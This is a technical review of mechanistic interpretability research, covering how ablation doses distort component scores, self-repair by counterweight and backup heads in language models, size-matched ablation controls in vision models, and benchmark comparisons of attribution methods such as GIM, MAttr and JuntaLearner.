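### Every ablation has a dose

Zero, mean and resample ablation also set a component to some value, so each has a dose. The researcher does not choose this dose, and it differs from prompt to prompt. In the example where the core's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zero ablation has a dose of −2 on the true statement, twice as far from neutral as a full swap. On the false statement its dose is +2, which exaggerates the signal instead of removing it.

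Mean ablation averages out to a dose of 0 if the reference data contain equal numbers of true and false statements. On a single pair, the dose can still be far from 0, especially if the core's two values are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation put name mover 9.9 outside the natural range on 8% of prompt pairs and name mover 9.6 outside it on 40%. Resample ablation changes little if the replacement comes from a prompt of the same class, but produces nearly a full swap if it comes from one of the opposite class.

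This makes raw ablation scores hard to compare. Suppose a component directly contributes 5λ to the margin and its counterweights contribute −3λ, for a net contribution of 2λ. Moving λ from +1 to 0 lowers the margin by 2, and moving it from +1 to −2 lowers it by 6. Two components with identical roles would get scores of 2 and 6 if the ablation happened to give them these two doses. The counterweights cancel 60% of the direct effect in both cases, so the dose changes the size of the score but not the share that is canceled.

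The problem is smaller for averages than for single prompts. Any fixed replacement value has opposite doses on the two statements of a pair, so the doses average to 0. If responses were linear at all doses, zero and mean ablation would give the same average score over balanced pairs. The two averages can differ when responses level off outside the natural range or the data are unbalanced. Activation patching with a matched prompt avoids the problem because its dose is always −1.

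Differences in intervention size might also explain some of the variation between tokens that led Rushing and Nanda to doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this, and the scale does not directly apply to ordinary text, where prompts have no matched partners.

### Counterweights or dormant backups?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair comes from releasing existing opposition between components rather than from recruiting a backup component. The negative name movers fit this account well. When the team varied how much name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contributed, head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as any other head's. Erasure neurons also fit the account, as does the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured in intact models.

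Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, was an apparent exception because its response was curved. The curve was partly due to head 10.7, which was also responding and masked some of 11.10's response. Setting 10.7 to the same dose as the name movers, so that it could not react by itself, made the response of 11.10 almost straight and nearly four times as steep.

The backup heads fit this description less well. Six of the eight on the original list are in later layers than the two name movers in the test. Four of these six have reliable slopes, but the steepest is only −0.127, and the other two, heads 10.1 and 10.6, show no measurable response. A negative slope also does not mean that a head opposes the answer in the intact model. In the test by Gong and colleagues, the backups already helped a little before the removal and helped more after it, so "release of an opposition" describes them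 poorly.

The dose scale may hide part of what backups do. Changing the dose alters only what differs between the two prompts, here which of the two names is the answer. Whatever the name movers write on both prompts stays in place at every dose. If backups respond to a general sign that some name has been copied, swapping the names would not remove that sign, but deleting the name movers would. McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction for the right name and found that most backups behaved much as before, which is compatible with this explanation.

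Gupta and colleagues made a more direct comparison by either ablating the name mover heads, which retrieve the right name, or removing these heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. Removing this direct input changed the contribution of copy-suppression heads but not that of the selected backup heads. The backup heads contributed more only after the full ablation, so they appear to respond to changes elsewhere in the network. This result is compatible with a gradual response, but not with one in which each backup head simply reads the name movers' output and counteracts it.

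Changing two core neurons at once also tests the linear account. If the neurons influence later directions independently and linearly, the joint effect should equal the sum of their separate effects. In Mistral, the joint effect was larger than the sum at low doses. In Gemma, it was smaller at full inversion (0.43, against 0.34 + 0.13 = 0.47). A straight line therefore describes the response to one chosen intervention better than it describes how several interact.

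Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with almost no response in the intact model could still activate after an ablation. Their results show that such activation isn't needed to explain copy suppression or most of the directions they tested. For the backup heads, the evidence favours a gradual response over a sudden one, but it doesn't show that these heads only counteract other components.

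### Why the normalization estimates differ

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to the final normalization, while Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% to it. One reason for the difference is that Rushing and Nanda's resample ablations tend to shorten the residual stream, while the opposite or exaggerated values in the dose experiments can lengthen it.

The percentages also measure different things. The 30% is a share of the removed head's direct effect, whereas the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution. The 4.5% is the largest value among three neurons in three models and occurs at dose −7. At full inversion, the largest share is 0.6%. In half of the cases checked, normalization would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling alone also cannot turn a neuron that opposes the verdict into one that supports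 it.

The lower estimate therefore rules out normalization as the explanation for counterweights, but it does not refute the higher estimate for deletions. Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not apply to deletions, where they would still hold the divisor fixed.

### Are the responses artefacts?

More broadly, compensation may be a by-product of the ablation itself. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can produce a combination of internal values that no input could. Models have not learned to respond sensibly to such combinations, so some self-repair may reveal little about how they normally work.

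*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how this could mislead researchers. An unnatural state can activate computations that never occur on real inputs, and these "hidden pathways" may produce the expected output. Also, a change with no visible effect on one set of prompts may alter behaviour on another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers lack a ground truth for telling harmless cases from misleading ones in a real network.

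Keeping doses between +1 and −1 answers part of the objection, because the core's values then stay between two that it takes naturally. But at dose −1, the core carries the signal for a false statement while the rest of the model processes a true one, which is still an unnatural combination. The intact model gives stronger evidence, because its counterweights oppose the verdict and its neighbouring layers write opposing signals even without an intervention.

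The effect of a disturbance depends on its direction as well as its size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates the residual stream towards various directions without changing its length, and finds that models are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### Size-matched controls in a vision model

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied the same idea to ablation. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which pass information along a sequence through a running state. They mean-ablated each of 12 attention and Mamba blocks in the smallest version and measured accuracy on 50,000 images. For every ablation, they also ran a control that added the same change to the residual stream with its entries shuffled. The shuffled change has the same size and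 enters at the same place, but is no longer related to what the block computed.

Removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount. The average difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Removing the block that looked most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while its shuffled control lowered it by 1.29, so the block's high score mostly reflects a sensitive position in the network. A second control, which flipped the signs of randomly chosen entries, led to the same conclusion.

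The controls can detect the effect of a block's content when that content matters more. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer without Mamba layers, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls. In its first layer, however, the shuffled control did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation did 1.4, so a shuffled change is not always a neutral standard. Kousar and Zia note that shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small. MambaVision's difference between real ablations and controls is near zero partly because ablating its blocks does little damage. Relative to that damage, content mattered about as much as in Swin-T, another image transformer.

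Joint removals gave different results. The table compares the effect on accuracy, in percentage points, of removing all blocks of one type together and removing them one at a time. The controls used the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage to keep the blocks' changes aligned.

| Blocks | Real, sum of singles | Real, together | Shuffled, sum of singles | Shuffled, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
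| Six Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.11 | 1.80 |
| Six attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 3.09 | 7.81 |

Even meaningless disturbances do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, up to 2.5 times as much for the attention blocks. A joint effect larger than the sum is therefore not enough to show that components compensate for each other. But actual removals have a much larger joint effect, 7 times the sum for attention, and size and alignment cannot account for the difference. For pairs of blocks, the control disturbances reproduced most of the excess over the sum, and only one of the four strongest pairs clearly exceeded its control.

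Kousar and Zia did not measure whether the remaining blocks changed their behaviour, so their evidence for compensation is indirect. Accuracy can also stay unchanged until the damage is large enough that the correct answer no longer scores highest, as in Ye's sorting experiments. They tested image classifiers in which the Mamba blocks always precede the attention blocks within a stage, so their result cannot separate the effect of a block's type from the effect of its position. The result does add a second source of error to ablation scores, because a sensitive position can make a component's score too high, while compensation can make it too low. A ranking based on single ablations mixes these two errors.

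## Benchmark tests of corrected attribution methods

Compensation inside a softmax or a normalization follows known formulas, so a gradient method can try to correct for it. Edin and colleagues do this with Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which changes how gradients pass backwards through the model. GIM did much better than uncorrected gradients on a public benchmark, but in a related test most of its improvement came from a change unrelated to compensation. Newer methods have overtaken it, and researchers disagree about whether the benchmark's main metric measures the right thing.

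### Three changes to the backward pass

GIM keeps the formula and both forward passes of edge attribution patching. It changes only the backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as the original method:

1. At each softmax, it recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 and uses these weights to calculate the gradient.
2. At each normalization, it treats the divisor as a constant.
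3. Wherever the model multiplies two computed values, it halves the gradient passed to each of them.

A softmax temperature divides the attention scores before the softmax exponentiates them. A higher temperature makes the weights more equal. In the earlier head with attention scores (4, 4, 0) and values (1, 1, 0), the gradient for the first score was 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the scores become (2, 2, 0) and the weights become (0.468, 0.468, 0.063). The gradient is then 0.468 × 0.063, or about 0.030, more than six times as large.

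Multiplying by the change in score, 4, gives 0.119 for each of the two positions and 0.237 for both. The uncorrected gradients give 0.036 for both, and removing both scores actually lowers the output by 0.324. The new estimate is therefore much closer to the joint effect, and much further from the effect of removing either score alone, which is 0.009. (The third change then halves it, because the head multiplies its weights by the values.)

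Differentiating a softmax at a temperature of 2 normally adds a factor of ½. The code in PyHealth, a health-care modeling library, omits this factor, as does the original implementation, according to the code's comments. Including the factor would reduce the estimate for the two positions to 0.119.

No single temperature is right for every head. In this example, a temperature of 2.5 would give 0.333, close to the joint effect, and a temperature of 3 would give 0.412, which is too high. The correction leaves heads without redundancy almost unchanged. If the second position's value is 0 instead of 1, the gradient for the first score is 0.25 at either temperature. But the correction also raises scores for saturated attention, where nothing compensates. For the head with scores (8, 0) and values (1, 0), the estimate rises from 0.003 to 0.14, while the true effect is 0.5. The temperature change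 may therefore improve an attribution by correcting for saturation instead of compensation.

Holding the divisor constant removes the term that lets normalization lower a component's score. The halving corrects the double counting at products. In the earlier example with a query of 4X and a key of 5X, halving reduces the estimate from 360 to the true change of 180.

Halving the gradient works only if the component supplies both the query and the key. Suppose the key is fixed at 15 and only the query depends on X. The true change is still 180, which the plain gradient predicts exactly, but halving the gradient gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that one component's output may contribute much more to the query than to the key.

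The halving also compounds for queries and keys, because a gradient passes through two products before reaching them, first that of weights and values and then that of queries and keys. The default settings of the team's PyPI package, *gim explain*, therefore multiply gradients by 0.25 for queries and keys and by 0.5 for values.

### Earlier rules for the backward pass

Two of the three changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that use custom rules to pass a share of the output back through each operation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treated the normalization divisor and the attention weights as constants. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divided the gradient by the number of factors in a product, a rule they justified with Shapley values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)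 uses similar rules, under the name RelP, as a drop-in replacement for integrated gradients.

Treating the attention weights as constants avoids the softmax problem, but components that determine where a head attends then get no credit through that head's queries and keys. This can still work better than the ordinary gradient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared the two methods on 565 images with a vision transformer. Scores from ordinary gradients through the softmax matched the labelled objects less well in every setting tested, and were no better at identifying the pixels that affected the output. The experiment did not include a higher temperature.

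### The benchmark and its two measures

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are the name-completion task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenge set. Each prompt comes with a fixed contrasting prompt. A public leaderboard ranks submissions by their results on the private part of the test data.

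A submitted method ranks all the connections in the model. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones and replaces everything that flows through the others with its value on the contrasting prompt. It then computes

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the contrasting prompt's answer, C is the circuit, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every connection replaced. An f of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and an f of 1 means that it matches the model. If the whole model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit has −2, and some circuit reaches 10, then f is 12/6 = 2. A circuit can outperform the whole model in this way by leaving out components that oppose the right answer.

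The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and summarizes the resulting curve with two numbers:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help a behaviour, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including anything that makes the right answer less likely.

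### Results for circuits

Edin and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for the version of integrated gradients that blends the inputs, and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. GIM beat both in all eleven combinations of task and model. Its smallest lead over integrated gradients was on arithmetic, 1.09 to 0.99. Their table also includes exact edge patching, which measures the effect of replacing one connection at a time, but only for three combinations.

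| Task and model | Plain edge attribution | Integrated gradients | GIM | Exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 | 0.85 |

Exact patching scores slightly higher than GIM in GPT-2 small, where backup heads are best documented, but far lower in Qwen. Plain attribution patching uses gradients to approximate exact patching, but a closer approximation alone can't explain GIM's large lead over exact patching in Qwen.

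The CMD results don't support the idea that GIM detects joint effects that exact patching misses. Exact patching also does badly on CMD in Qwen, with distances of 0.49 and 0.36. Plain edge attribution scores 0.15 and 0.07 on the same tasks, although it too assesses one connection at a time. Something other than compensation must be worsening exact patching's results there.

On CMD, GIM has no advantage over integrated gradients. Both average 0.07, compared with 0.08 for plain edge attribution and 0.75 for a random ranking. For CMD, the team ranks connections by the absolute value of their scores, while for CPR it also uses the sign, so that harmful connections come last. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones, which would improve only its CPR score. If so, GIM's lead on CPR is mostly evidence that it corrects wrong signs, rather than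 scores that were too small. The two problems overlap, because normalization can make a helpful head's score negative.

The team also considers CMD flawed because a method that correctly gives an opposing component a large negative score will include it early, which lowers f and increases the distance from 1. This objection is partly valid for small circuits, but a circuit meant to reproduce the model's behaviour must eventually include the opposing components. A method that also identified the helpful components correctly would not need to leave the opposing ones out.

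### Results for input tokens, and which change matters

GIM can also score the tokens of a prompt by comparing each token's embedding with that of a blank space. Edin and colleagues tested this on seven models and six datasets of questions, factual claims, reviews and social media posts. They replaced tokens with blanks, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averaged the fall in the output as a share of its original value. This average is called comprehensiveness, and a better ranking gives a higher value. Sufficiency is calculated the same way but starts with the lowest-scoring tokens, so a better ranking gives a lower value.

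For Llama 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for the plain gradient, 0.20 for integrated gradients, 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. AttnLRP also came closest to GIM overall. Across the 30 model-dataset pairs tested with both methods, GIM had higher comprehensiveness in 17 and AttnLRP in 9, with four ties. GIM did better on sufficiency in 21 pairs and AttnLRP in 5. AttnLRP already divides gradients at products but does not raise the softmax temperature, so most of the gain over plain gradients is possible without the temperature change.

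The team then tested GIM on five models, removing one change at a time. The last two columns of the table are averages over all 30 model-dataset pairs.

| Change removed | Comprehensiveness, Llama 1B on BoolQ | Average loss of comprehensiveness | Average worsening of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | – | – |
| Softmax temperature | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Constant normalization | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
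| Halving at products | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The halving helps most on average, and it corrects an overestimate that occurs even when nothing compensates. Constant normalization also helps considerably, but Qwen 3B usually had higher comprehensiveness without it. The temperature change, which the team designed for attention self-repair, contributes almost nothing on average. Much of its small benefit for sufficiency comes from one model-dataset pair, Qwen 3B on hate-speech posts.

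The exact temperature seems to matter little. On FEVER, comprehensiveness for Llama 1B was 0.60 at a temperature of 1, 0.62 at 2 and 0.60 at 100, where the recomputed weights are almost uniform. Edin and colleagues find that the best temperature differs for each pair of model and dataset. They chose 2 based on one Gemma model's results on two of the six datasets, so results on those two datasets are not independent tests of that choice.

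Removing changes one at a time has the same weakness as ablating components one at a time, since the other changes may make up for the loss. The team therefore also added each change separately to the plain gradient. For Llama 1B on BoolQ, the temperature change alone raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.35, but removing it from the complete method lowered comprehensiveness by only 0.01, because the other two changes together make it nearly redundant. In Llama 3B, adding the temperature change alone lowered comprehensiveness from 0.45 to 0.25.

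Edin and colleagues describe the changes as synergistic, with a combined effect far greater than the sum of their separate effects. On BoolQ this holds for four of the five models, but in Llama 1B the combined gain (0.51) is smaller than the sum of the separate gains (0.69).

These tests removed only input tokens. The team did not repeat them for circuits, because circuits take more compute, and assumed that the findings would carry over. That assumption is especially uncertain for the temperature change, which affects the queries and keys inside a model more directly than it affects the tokens. When the team scored whole layers, GIM did best in early layers, and integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late ones. In the cases of attention self-repair that the team selected, the temperature-adjusted gradient was closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient was. The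 temperature change therefore works as designed inside a single head, but its effect on a whole circuit has not been measured.

### What the scores can establish

The benchmark replaces many connections at once, so it avoids the main weakness of single ablations. But it only partly tests whether a method has found redundant components. A circuit needs just one input to each OR gate to perform the task, so a method loses points only if it misses both inputs.

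The benchmark also uses only the order of the scores. Dividing every score by three would leave CPR and CMD unchanged, so neither can be used to tell whether a method has removed a uniform underestimate. A better result means that the new method has improved an order that compensation or some other error had distorted.

Nobody knows a real model's true circuit, so the best achievable CPR or CMD is also unknown. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a small model to contain a known circuit for name completion, which let them check directly which connections a method finds. Gong and colleagues note that a circuit found in the intact model may no longer explain the model's behaviour once that circuit is disturbed, in which case a single ranking cannot describe both states.

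*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out a problem with CPR: f has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide low values at others. CPR also gives most weight to large circuits. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the connections, and less than 1% lies below a circuit size of 1%. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because f rises from 0 to 1 over the last half of the range.

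A circuit that reproduced the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1. GIM exceeds 1 on all eleven combinations, so its circuits must outperform the whole model at some sizes. Such circuits may be useful to someone who wants to strengthen a behaviour, but they poorly describe what the model does. CPR also rewards a circuit for favouring the right answer on questions the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly answers 122 of the 586 public test questions in ARC's challenge set.

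Other tests rank the methods differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares integrated gradients with a greedy search that uses actual patching. In the four larger models, the circuits from integrated gradients kept 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the search kept 79% to 99%. One possible reason is that a greedy search keeps at least one of several interchangeable connections, while a gradient can miss them all.

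### Methods that learn from joint interventions

Corti, where GIM's first author works, announced that GIM had topped the benchmark's leaderboard. Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), by Arora and colleagues, has since taken first place with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Arora and colleagues also ran GIM and AttnLRP themselves on the public test data, and MAttr beat both by a statistically significant margin.

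MAttr learns its scores by training. At each step, it picks a random circuit size and converts each component's current score into a number between 0 and 1, with higher scores giving higher numbers. A component assigned 0.8 then outputs 80% of its own value plus 20% of its value on the contrasting prompt. The method runs the model with all these mixtures in place and adjusts the scores to favour the right answer. It never tests a component alone, so a score reflects what the component contributes while many others are partly missing.

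The rankings from MAttr and the weaker gradient methods differ clearly for MLP layers but not for attention heads. If the same is true of connections, correcting the softmax targets attention, where gradient rankings were already fairly good.

Training directly on the logit difference also encourages circuits that outperform the model. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) split each CPR into the areas below and above f = 1, and found that most of MAttr's lead came from the area above. They also compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark, ranking components instead of connections. The average CMD works out to 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner, but MAttr's ranking was still better at finding small circuits that preserve the behaviour.

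JuntaLearner draws sets of attention heads, replaces the heads' values with those from the contrasting prompt, and learns which sets do the most damage when replaced. The sets start large and shrink as training continues. JuntaLearner can also hold some later heads at their original values so they cannot compensate. In the name-completion circuit, this kind of intervention raises the measured effect of the name movers from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowers that of the backups from 0.74 to 0.60, so the name movers rank above the backups, as their roles suggest.

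Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested rankings on five tasks and three models using three measures. The first is faithfulness. The second, kill, is how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is replaced. Kill requires a method to find all the interchangeable components, which faithfulness does not. The third, net, is kill minus the average damage that the same replacement does to other tasks. The average of each measure gives small circuits more weight than CPR does, and gives no extra credit for outperforming the model.

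| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Plain edge attribution | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner does no better on average than exact patching of single heads, even on kill. It reaches 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54 with settings tuned for each task, but the team chose those settings using the same measures. Its main advantage is speed in large models. On Llama 3.1 8B it takes about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching on the slowest task.

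Holding later heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness, possibly because those two scores are measured with the rest of the model free to respond, while the ranking was learned with those responses blocked. Within JuntaLearner, training on sets of heads beat training on single heads on all three scores in all three models.

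The kill and net tests cover only about the top 25 heads, so the near-tie with exact patching is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's argument that the most important heads stay near the top of a ranking despite compensation.
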